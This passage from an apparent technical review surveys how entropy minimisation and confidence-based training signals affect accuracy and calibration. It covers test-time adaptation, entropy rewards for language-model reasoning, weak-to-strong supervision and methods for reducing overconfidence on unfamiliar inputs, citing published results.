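Grandvalet and Bengio combined entropy minimisation with the likelihood loss on labelled examples, which tied the classes to their correct names. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) reports that Grandvalet and Bengio applied this method to logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, and found that it helped when outliers had corrupted the data.

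Entropy minimisation can help even without labels. Suppose a new camera lowers all the logits of a network that tells cats from dogs, so that the logit for one cat falls below zero and the network mistakes it for a dog. Suppose also that entropy minimisation can change only the offset that the network adds to every logit.

| Picture | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 3.2 |
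| Cat | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Cat | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Dog | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| Dog | −4.0 | −2.8 |
| Dog | −4.5 | −3.3 |

The two correctly classified cats raise the offset more than the other four pictures lower it. It settles at about 1.2, between the cats and the dogs, and the model then classifies the third cat correctly.

If the camera had lowered every logit by another 2.5, the network would classify all six pictures as dogs. Every picture would then push the offset down, and it would keep falling without limit. The network's confidence in all six answers would approach 100%, even though three of them were wrong.

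### Adapting a classifier to the pictures it receives

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) adapted a finished classifier while it was in use, without any labelled examples. For each batch of test pictures, Tent recalculates the averages and spreads used to normalise the network's internal signals. It then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the network's predictions, changing only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of the weights. Wang and colleagues justified lowering entropy by noting that, on damaged pictures from CIFAR-100, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct.

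The table shows error rates. The CIFAR pictures have the most severe of five levels of damage, such as noise or blur.

| Test | No adaptation | New normalisation only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| From house numbers to handwritten digits | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| From handwritten digits to house numbers | 71.3% | not given | 79.8% |

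Most of the improvement on damaged CIFAR pictures came from the new normalisation, and entropy minimisation added another 3 to 5 points. On ImageNet-C, a damaged version of ImageNet, entropy minimisation cut the error from 49.9% to 44.0%. In the last row, the network started with fewer than a third of its answers right, and Tent made it worse.

Later work also measured calibration. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.3% to 12.6%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose by about 12 points, from 50% to 62%, while its accuracy rose by only about 5 points. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent tripled calibration error on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Calibration error rose steadily during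 adaptation, even though the type of noise stayed the same.

Other methods can avoid this problem. On a test that moves from computer-rendered images to photographs, *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports an ECE of 2.97% for an entropy-based method and 0.65% for its own, which doesn't minimise entropy directly. A method in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) leaves out the most uncertain images and treats uncertainty in the model separately from uncertainty in the data. It raised accuracy on damaged images from 39.8% to 65.9% and lowered ECE from 7.5% to 3.3%.

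All these pictures still belong to one of the network's classes. If a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is shown a fox, both answers are wrong, but the entropy objective still rewards confidence in one of them. *COME* (2024) criticizes the objective on similar grounds, arguing that confident predictions can help accuracy but are not justified for every test picture.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

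Press and colleagues ran Tent for up to 50,000 steps, far longer than usual. Accuracy first rose and then fell, and the turning point depended on the pictures. To find out why, they studied the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a class.

Throughout the run, the embeddings of the test pictures formed increasingly tight clusters. While accuracy was rising, the clusters stayed close to the embeddings of the original training pictures of the same classes, and tighter clustering correlated with larger accuracy gains (0.70). Later the clusters drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). The last layer does not change during adaptation, so it probably misclassifies embeddings that have moved too far.

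One of their experiments is evidence against the idea that entropy minimisation works by reinforcing correct answers. They took noisy ImageNet pictures and removed every picture the network initially classified correctly, about 45% of the set. Adapting the network to the rest still raised accuracy on held-out pictures by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points for the full set. Even after they removed all pictures whose true class was among the network's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.9 points.

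In the cat-and-dog example, adapting only to the misclassified cat would have made things worse. A network with 1,000 classes can be wrong in more ways, and its wrong answers may still contain useful information. If it mistakes one breed of terrier for another, making its features more terrier-like could help with other pictures. This explanation is a guess, but the experiment shows that adaptation can improve accuracy without starting from correct answers.

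### Entropy as the only reward for reasoning

Language models can learn from their own confidence in the same way. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, replaced the correctness reward in GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, with

reward = −(average entropy of the next-token predictions in the response).

Training therefore makes a solution more likely if the model wrote it with more certainty than its other attempts at the same question. This method, called RENT, raised accuracy in all 30 combinations of six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and five sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with two controls, one that rewarded putting the answer in the required format and one that gave a random reward of 0 or 1.

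| Questions | Before | Format reward | Random reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 34.2% | 36.5% |
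| Average | 50.2% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 57.7% |

About a third of the average gain also appeared with random rewards, so that part did not come from rewarding confidence. The rest is better evidence of an effect, because across all six models the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations. But except on GSM8K, the models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, though they trained without the answers. As with Tent, the results therefore show how sharpening affects the inputs it is applied to, and they provide little evidence about new subjects. On GSM8K, which had separate training questions, Mistral-7B gained 11 points and the other five models gained about 1 point or less.

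Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make the method fail catastrophically and that using it without safeguards could be dangerous. They still call the model well calibrated overall, because its confidence and accuracy rose together during training. This shows that the two were correlated, but calibration also requires confidence to match accuracy. A model whose confidence rose from 80% to 99% while its accuracy rose from 50% to 55% would show the same pattern. They don't report expected calibration error, which would measure this gap. They also found that confidence in the tokens of the final answer correlated only weakly with accuracy, and that confidence over the last stretch of the response, including some of the reasoning, was a better predictor.

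Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results in *No Free Lunch*, a follow-up with longer training. They trained models on 7,500 maths problems with three rewards for confidence, including RENT's. Most models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually below their starting accuracy, and some runs broke down, with responses suddenly getting shorter. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, not from better reasoning.

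Zhang and colleagues blame the decline on overconfidence. As entropy fell, the models used words such as "but" and "wait" less often, and these words often mark where a model reconsiders a step. Zhang and colleagues also found little benefit for models already trained to follow instructions, whereas all six models that improved with RENT had this training. Training on the test questions may explain part of the difference, but neither study tested this.

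### Why more training problems can make things worse

A related reward uses agreement instead of entropy. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one. Take a question with two possible answers, three attempts, and a probability p of the correct answer. The average push on the correct answer's logit is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

compared with p(1 − p) when the reward checks the real answer. At p = 0.6 the pushes are 0.048 and 0.24. At p = 0.4 they are −0.048 and 0.24, so the agreement reward makes the correct answer even less likely.

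*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards of this kind, based on entropy or on agreement. All of them sharpened the model's initial preferences, and training eventually collapsed with each one. The timing depended mainly on the model, not on the details of the method. However, training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer, while with 512 or more, rewards consistently rose as accuracy fell.

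The number of problems should not matter if training only sharpens each problem towards its own most likely answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why it does matter, using the same kind of shared offset as in the cat-and-dog example. In a language model, the offset might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each problem has its own weight, which receives 1/N of the training signal when there are N problems, but the offset receives the signal from all of them. With more problems, the answer to each takes longer to settle, so the offset has more time to grow and push all the answers to the same one.

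In Ding's model, collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F)).

λ is how strongly the offset affects each problem, δ is the size of the random disturbance that starts the growth, F is the initial push from the formula above, and F* is the largest possible value of F, 0.096. With λ = 0.2, δ = 0.01 and an initial confidence of 62%, collapse begins at about 220 problems. With an initial confidence of 73%, it begins at about 2,000, and above 79% the offset shrinks instead of growing.

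In a small network resembling a language model, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. The theory was much worse at predicting which individual runs would fail, and did no better than forecasting that every run would collapse. High initial confidence protects a model only from this collective failure. If the model is confidently wrong about a problem, the agreement reward still makes it more confident in its wrong answer.

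### A strong model that overrules its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) rewarded confidence for a different purpose in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. The small model labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. The large model could therefore learn the mistakes too.

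Their auxiliary confidence loss lets the large model trust itself when it disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h).

CE is the likelihood loss for a label that can be a probability. For a yes-or-no question, f is the large model's probability of "yes" and w is the small model's. The hardened prediction h is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues raised α over the first fifth of training from zero to a final value of 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others.

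Training with this loss is equivalent to training towards the target (1 − α)w + αh, where w is the small model's probability and h is the large model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold. Suppose the small model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, the large model gives it 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the loss pushes the large model's probability up from 0.7 rather than down towards 0.2, even if "yes" is wrong.

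The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This guards against the collapse in the cat-and-dog example. When the network labelled all six pictures as dogs, the three cats still had the highest logits, so a threshold in the middle would have labelled all six correctly. But the method requires knowing how common each class is. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, and simpler confidence losses worked poorly when one class was much more common than the other.

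The measure of success was the share of the accuracy gap that training recovered. It is 0% if the large student model does no better than its small teacher, and 100% if it does as well as it would with correct labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median over 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It mainly reduced the student's agreement with the teacher's mistakes. The loss slightly hurt smaller students. It also had little effect or lowered performance when teacher and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse on a task even with correct labels. On chess puzzles and on predicting human preferences between chatbot responses, other methods worked best.

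These results concern accuracy and agreement on test questions from the same datasets. They don't show whether the students were calibrated, or how confident they were on other tasks.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tried the loss with two teachers on Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. The figures are shares of the gap recovered.

| Teacher | Task | Ordinary training | With the confidence loss |
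|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science) | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense) | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% |

On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the teacher, the loss left the student less accurate than its teacher. With a better teacher, the same loss helped on the same questions, possibly because the student's own predictions had become worth reinforcing.

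Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, favour confidence by swapping the roles of teacher and student in the likelihood loss. If w is the teacher's probability of "yes" and f is the student's, the swapped loss is −f ln w − (1 − f) ln(1 − w). This is linear in f, so if the teacher gives "yes" 60%, the loss is lowest when the student gives it 100%. A variant, reverse KL divergence, subtracts the student's entropy, which moves the minimum back to 60%. Yao and colleagues prove that reverse KL makes the student better than its teacher by at least the amount they disagree, provided that only the student's last layer is trained and its features can represent the truth exactly. Both swapped losses gave higher accuracy than the ordinary ones in most of their tests.

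### When confidence is a good enough guide

He et al. state that rewarding confidence without checking answers works only if the model's initial confidence agrees with correctness. Suppose a model's favourite answer is right on 70 of 100 questions, and on those it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its favourite is wrong and it answers correctly only 20% of the time. If training acts on each question separately until the model always gives its favourite answer, accuracy rises from 48% to 70%. On a less familiar subject where the favourite is right on only 30 of 100 questions, the same training lowers accuracy from 32% to 30%.

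Confidence reaches 100% on both subjects. The model is then overconfident by 30 points on the familiar subject and 70 on the unfamiliar one, and its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. So the condition protects accuracy but not calibration. Confidence stays meaningful only if training stops early or something else limits the sharpening.

Accuracy can also improve without this condition. Besides the experiment with misclassified ImageNet pictures, He and colleagues found that training on a small set of problems avoided collapse even when the model's initial top answers were all wrong. Short training runs and small problem sets seem to allow useful changes to the shared weights before the wrong answers do much damage.

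The condition is hardest to check on unfamiliar inputs, which usually have no labels. Press and colleagues tested how well a network's average confidence predicted its accuracy on 23 sets of unusual pictures. The prediction was off by 26 percentage points on average, and by 50 on pictures of classes outside ImageNet. They then estimated accuracy from how many answers changed during a short period of entropy minimisation, treating more changes as a sign of lower accuracy and giving more weight to answers that had been confident. This reduced the average error to 6 points.

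In a more selective approach, Lang and colleagues trained the large model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question, and used its own answers as labels only when the predicted probability was above 80%. This raised the share of the gap recovered on BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher from −11% to 15%. But the predictor, like the confidence it was meant to check, was unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. After training on school maths problems, it separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.69. After training only on science questions, its AUROC on the maths problems was 0.48, slightly worse than chance.

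## Which training signals keep confidence down on unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers have tried four ways to keep confidence down on unfamiliar inputs. They limit confidence on the training data, reward certainty only when the answer is right, correct the network after training, or train on extra inputs that stand in for unfamiliar ones. Penalizing confidence on training pictures leaves the same gap as rewarding it, because neither involves unfamiliar pictures. Only the stand-ins add anything unfamiliar to the loss. They have produced some of the largest drops in confidence, but mostly on the kinds of pictures they cover.

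### Holding confidence down on familiar pictures

Label smoothing trains the network towards a probability of 1 − α for the labelled class, instead of 1, and divides α equally among the other classes. With ten classes and α = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the network gives 0.95 to the labelled class and 0.0056 to each of the others. The labelled class's logit is then 5.1 higher than each of the others, and a larger gap raises the loss.

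Focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ ln p, sets no such ceiling. It still rewards confidence all the way to p = 1, but more and more weakly. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that its gradient on the last layer is the gradient of the likelihood loss multiplied by

(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 3, this factor is 1.29 at p = 0.1, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Training therefore makes larger updates than usual on badly classified pictures and almost none on well classified ones. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that when γ is about 7 or higher, the gradient nearly vanishes while p is still around 0.5, and training fails.

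Label smoothing and focal loss distort probabilities in the opposite direction to a sharpening term. For the smudged pictures, 80% of which are labelled "cat", label smoothing with α = 0.05 lowers the forecast that minimizes the loss from 0.80 to 0.77, and focal loss with γ = 3 lowers it to 0.59. On a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, focal loss made the network underconfident. It raised ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%, and the best temperature afterwards was 0.5.

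Mukhoti and colleagues also tested whether these losses help a network trained on CIFAR-10 tell CIFAR-10 test pictures from pictures of house numbers and from CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy noise. They ranked the pictures by the entropy of the network's prediction. The table gives AUROC for a 110-layer network and a wide 26-layer one.

| Loss | House numbers, 110 layers | House numbers, wide | Noisy pictures, 110 layers | Noisy pictures, wide |
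|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 0.617 | 0.968 | 0.775 | 0.811 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 0.687 | 0.846 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.967 | 0.982 | 0.823 | 0.822 |

Focal loss improved separation in all four tests, and label smoothing worsened it in three. On the 110-layer network, label smoothing improved calibration on familiar pictures, cutting the ECE from 4.4% to 2.1%, but worsened detection of noise. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, label smoothing instead helped the network tell digits from clothing, but they ranked pictures by the largest logit and used much easier pictures.

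In the first row of the table, two architectures trained with the same loss on the same pictures had AUROCs of 0.617 and 0.968 on house numbers. For the wide network, changing the loss changed AUROC by less than that gap. This is expected if the loss leaves a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs largely undetermined.

### Why softening does not undo sharpening

A training penalty need not shrink every logit by the same factor, so it may not cancel a sharpening term the way halving every logit would cancel doubling them. In the ten-class example, the gradient of label smoothing on the correct logit is p − 0.95, so training raises that logit at p = 0.6 and lowers it at p = 0.99. Clear and merely adequate pictures of cats therefore end up with similar confidence, which is the compression that Wang and colleagues criticized. Training doesn't adjust the fox's logits directly, so how much they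 shrink depends on the weights they share with the cats' logits. If they shrink less than those of the clearest cats, the fox moves up the confidence ranking.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, ran an experiment that shows the problem clearly. They treated a picture's logits as a vector f with a length ‖f‖, the square root of the sum of the squared logits. The direction of the vector determines the answer, and for a given direction a longer vector means higher confidence. One of their losses adds a penalty of λ‖f‖ to the likelihood loss. The other, logit normalisation, computes the likelihood loss from

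f/(τ‖f‖)

instead of f. With τ = 0.04, every training picture then has a logit vector of length 25, whatever the network produced. Doubling the network's raw logits no longer lowers the loss, so training can improve only their direction. Once the network is in use, its confidence comes from the raw logits again.

The lengths in the table are averages for CIFAR-10 pictures and house numbers, and the other two measured columns are averages over six sets of unfamiliar pictures. The last column is a calculation that rescales each network's logits until a typical familiar picture has a confidence of 95%. It assumes that all the wrong classes tie and that unfamiliar pictures differ from familiar ones only in the length of the vector.

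| Loss | Length, familiar | Length, unfamiliar | FPR95 | AUROC | Confidence on unfamiliar pictures after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% | 0.916 | 90% |
| With a penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% | 0.733 | 92% |
| Logit normalisation | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% | 0.969 | 38% |

The penalty made the logits much smaller, as intended, but it did so on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures and made the two harder to tell apart. Training with the penalty sometimes failed to converge, which may partly explain the worse separation. Logit normalisation also produced small logits, but they were only a third as long on unfamiliar pictures as on familiar ones. On house numbers alone, FPR95 fell from 50.33% to 8.03%.

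The normalised loss ignores the length of the vector on every input, so the longer vectors on familiar pictures must come from the network and the optimiser. This helpful side effect of training varies in strength. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but on photographs of places it fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. Wei and colleagues also chose τ by testing on random noise, so the method did use some information about unfamiliar inputs, though not through the loss.

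Logit normalisation also leaves the raw confidences useless as probabilities. On CIFAR-10 the network had an accuracy of 94.7% and an ECE of 67.0%. Overconfidence can account for at most 5.3 points of that, so the network was severely underconfident. Temperature scaling brought ECE down to 0.4% on familiar pictures, but it has to sharpen every prediction to do so, including those on unfamiliar pictures. The last column of the table suggests that a gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar pictures would remain.

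### Rewarding certainty only when it is right

A penalty on all confidence treats right and wrong answers alike. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, proposed a loss that wants certainty for right answers and uncertainty for wrong ones. It sorts each batch of predictions into four groups: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). A prediction counts as uncertain if its entropy is above a threshold, which they set halfway between the average entropy of right answers and that of wrong answers early in training. The loss is

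ln(1 + (AU + IC)/(AC + IU)),

and training adds a multiple of it to the usual loss. It is zero when every right answer is certain and every wrong one is uncertain.

Krishnan and Tickoo damaged CIFAR-10 test pictures in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. For an ordinary 20-layer network, the new term reduced ECE at every level. ECE fell from 4.6% to 3.4% on undamaged pictures, from 18.3% to 11.4% at the middle level, and from 31.5% to 23.2% at the highest. They got better results with a Bayesian network. The term cut that network's average ECE from 11.9% to 5.4% at the highest level of damage on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.939 to 0.994.

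One weakness of the formula is that the term can fall when a confident mistake becomes more confident, which is the opposite of its purpose. Gradient descent cannot use whole-number counts, so each prediction adds a fraction to its group. If p is the confidence and u is the entropy squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, a mistake classed as certain adds (1 − p)(1 − u) to IC. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, a mistake adds 0.050 at a confidence of 0.90 but only 0.009 at 0.99, though the likelihood loss still penalizes it.

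The other weakness appears when the network has fitted all its training labels. IC and IU are then zero, and the loss becomes

ln(1 + AU/AC).

Once the network gets every training example right, the half of the term that taught it to be unsure has no effect. The other half rewards certainty on correct answers, so the term now only sharpens predictions. Unlike the full encouraging loss, it stops sharpening them once the entropy of every training prediction is below the threshold. A Brier-score reward for language models does not reduce to sharpening as long as the model still gets some training questions wrong.

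*MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) retested the loss on damaged images and on two datasets with naturally occurring shift. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE).

| Loss | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Damaged Tiny-ImageNet | Tissue slides | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 14.5% | 10.2% | 15.7% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy versus uncertainty | 17.8% | 25.4% | 11.3% | 16.0% | 20.2% |
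| Focal loss | 9.3% | 8.8% | 13.9% | 12.4% | 20.8% |
| Inverse focal loss | 16.4% | 13.1% | 16.3% | 14.2% | 29.9% |

The two-sided loss made calibration worse on both CIFAR datasets, which contradicts the original result on CIFAR-10. This is possibly because large networks tend to fit the CIFAR labels completely, leaving no training errors to learn from, while Tiny-ImageNet is harder to fit. Neo and colleagues used an 18-layer network, and a smaller network like the original one may have left more errors. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the loss helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

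Focal loss did better than the likelihood loss in every column. Inverse focal loss, which sharpens predictions, clearly raised ECE on the corrupted CIFAR images without lowering accuracy. This is some of the most direct evidence that a sharpening term can worsen calibration on mildly unfamiliar inputs. Inverse focal loss made no clear difference on the tissue slides and wildlife pictures.

Neo and colleagues also tested satellite pictures, where inverse focal loss cut ECE from 39.8% to 15.7%. That drop is weak evidence about overconfidence. The network trained with the plain loss was right 64.9% of the time, so overconfidence could have contributed at most 35.1 points to its 39.8% ECE. Either the network was underconfident on many pictures or the ECE figure is wrong.

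### Correcting the finished network

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished network's confidence using a temperature T chosen on held-out familiar data. The network still makes mistakes on held-out data, so this works even when its training errors have nearly vanished. But the same T is then applied to unfamiliar inputs, which may need a different correction, as they did in Li and Hoiem's experiments with faces.

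Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 80 combinations of image corruption type and severity. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online ads, then replaced some of the categories in its input with random ones. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE across each set of shifts. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting weights.

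| | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, upper quarter | ImageNet, middle | ImageNet, upper quarter | Adverts, middle | Adverts, upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% | 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling helped on images at every point in the table, but a large error remained under the stronger shifts. It made the results worse on the ad data. This would happen if the network were slightly underconfident on familiar click data, because the best temperature would then be below 1 and would sharpen its predictions on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

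The results on completely unfamiliar pictures were better than these figures suggest. When Ovadia and colleagues showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered confidence, producing the highest entropy of all the methods they compared. But it does little to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because it hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues with the plain loss, it moved the AUROC for house numbers from 0.617 to 0.597 on one network and from 0.968 to 0.976 on the other.

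Choosing T by a better criterion still leaves the network poorly calibrated on badly damaged pictures. Krishnan and Tickoo chose T by their accuracy-versus-uncertainty loss on held-out pictures. For the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, this reduced ECE to 2.1% on undamaged pictures, lower than training with the loss did. At the highest level of damage, ECE was still 27.7%, compared with 23.2% after training with the loss and 31.5% with no correction.

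### Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs

All the remedies so far leave confidence on the fox to chance or to a correction chosen without it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, instead added unfamiliar inputs to the training set and asked for an even split on them:

loss = (average of −ln p on familiar inputs) + β × (average of KL(U‖P) on stand-ins).

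U is the even split, P is the network's prediction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart they are. The divergence is zero if the prediction is an even split. With ten classes, it is 1.76 if the network gives one class 90% and divides the rest equally. This term has the form of an ordinary likelihood loss for pictures with completely random labels, so it pulls confidence down to the minimum of 10% without distorting the best forecast on familiar pictures.

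A two-dimensional example shows that the placement of the stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs matters a lot. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two classes of points, each drawn from its own Gaussian cluster, and on 100 stand-ins outside the clusters. The space was a square from −50 to 50 on each axis.

In the first version, the 100 stand-ins came from anywhere in the large square, about one per 100 units of area. The network remained overconfident in large regions near the two clouds, where no stand-in fell. In the second version, all 100 came from a smaller square running from −20 to 20, about one per 16 units of area. The network was then confident only around the labelled points. Its predictions were close to an even split everywhere else, including the outer part of the large square, which had no stand-ins.

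The loss, the number of stand-ins and the labelled points were the same both times. Stand-ins placed in a tight ring around the familiar data closed off the regions where the model was confident, while stand-ins scattered thinly over a large square left gaps. Lee and colleagues point out that enough stand-ins from the square would have worked too. That is easy in two dimensions, but a small CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and no set of stand-ins can fill a space with that many dimensions.

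Real pictures gave a similar result. When Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 pictures as stand-ins, FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 0.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 53.7% to 0.0% on pictures of scenes, neither of which the network had trained on. When they instead used house numbers as stand-ins for a network trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 86.3% to 0.2% on house numbers but rose from 86.4% to 90.1% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 86.0% to 89.5% on scenes. CIFAR-10's varied objects and backgrounds surround the house numbers, but house numbers cover only a small part of what is unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 network.

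Their solution was to generate stand-ins close to the familiar pictures. A generator network makes pictures, and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator is rewarded both for fooling the second network and for making pictures on which the classifier has low confidence, so it tends to produce pictures near the edge of the familiar data. For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered FPR95 on scenes from 86.0% to 60.9%. However, they chose β and other training settings using 1,000 pictures from each unfamiliar dataset. This makes the results on the datasets they call unseen look somewhat better than they would on data not used for tuning.

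### From random noise to in-between pictures

Hein and colleagues used noise as the stand-in, because it requires no guess about which other pictures a network will meet. Half of their noise consisted of training pictures with the pixels shuffled, and the rest was random. They blurred all of it to give it some structure. For a noise picture z, the loss adds

max over classes k of ln p_k(z),

the logarithm of the network's confidence. The worst-case version first searches for the most confidence-raising change to the noise, altering each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalises confidence there. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

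| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Low confidence on noise | Low confidence on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst-case noise | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Training on plain noise stopped the network from being overconfident on plain noise, but not on noise with a few small pixel changes. Training on the worst-case changes fixed this too, without reducing accuracy. Both methods also made the network much less confident on images of house numbers, which it had not seen in training. Neither method affected its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes resemble those of CIFAR-10 in style and composition.

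The theorem about ReLU networks still applies after worst-case training, but inputs must be scaled up more before the network becomes nearly certain. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor by which Hein and colleagues had to multiply a noise image to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains a network to give every class equal probability on real pictures from large existing collections. A varied collection should cover more of what the network might meet than noise does, but it is still limited to what people have collected. The developer also has to exclude pictures that belong to one of the classes.

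The newest approach builds stand-ins between the familiar pictures. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) proceed in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each training picture into a short list of numbers, or code, from which a decoder can rebuild the picture.
2. A calculation called optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move a smooth cloud of random points onto the codes. This divides the cloud into cells, one for each code.
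3. Neighbouring cells sometimes send their points in very different directions. The method ranks the borders between cells by the angle between the two codes and keeps those with the largest angles.
4. The method mixes the two codes on either side of such a border, and the decoder turns the mixture into a picture that belongs to no clear class.

These pictures make up half of every training batch, and the loss trains the model to give every class equal probability on them. Tang and colleagues compared the method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Except in the first row, the figures are average confidences.

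| | Ordinary training | Worst-case noise | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.8% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 98% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| House numbers | 84% | 82% | 56% | 13% |
| Classrooms | 77% | 65% | 69% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 82% | 81% | 65% |
| Noise | 86% | 65% | 10% | 16% |

This method brought average confidence on house numbers close to the floor of 10%. It was also the only method in the table that made a large difference on CIFAR-100, but average confidence there was still 65% when it should have been 10%. Errors rose by almost a third. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the error rose from 23.0% to 27.7%, and average confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 56% to 62%. So stand-ins between the familiar classes do not reliably cover neighbouring classes either.

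The retest results for training on worst-case noise are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Hein and colleagues reported 26% confidence on house numbers, but the retest found 82%. The retest also found 65% confidence on noise, the kind of input the method trains on. Differences in the network or the type of noise could explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that the method's benefit depends on implementation details.

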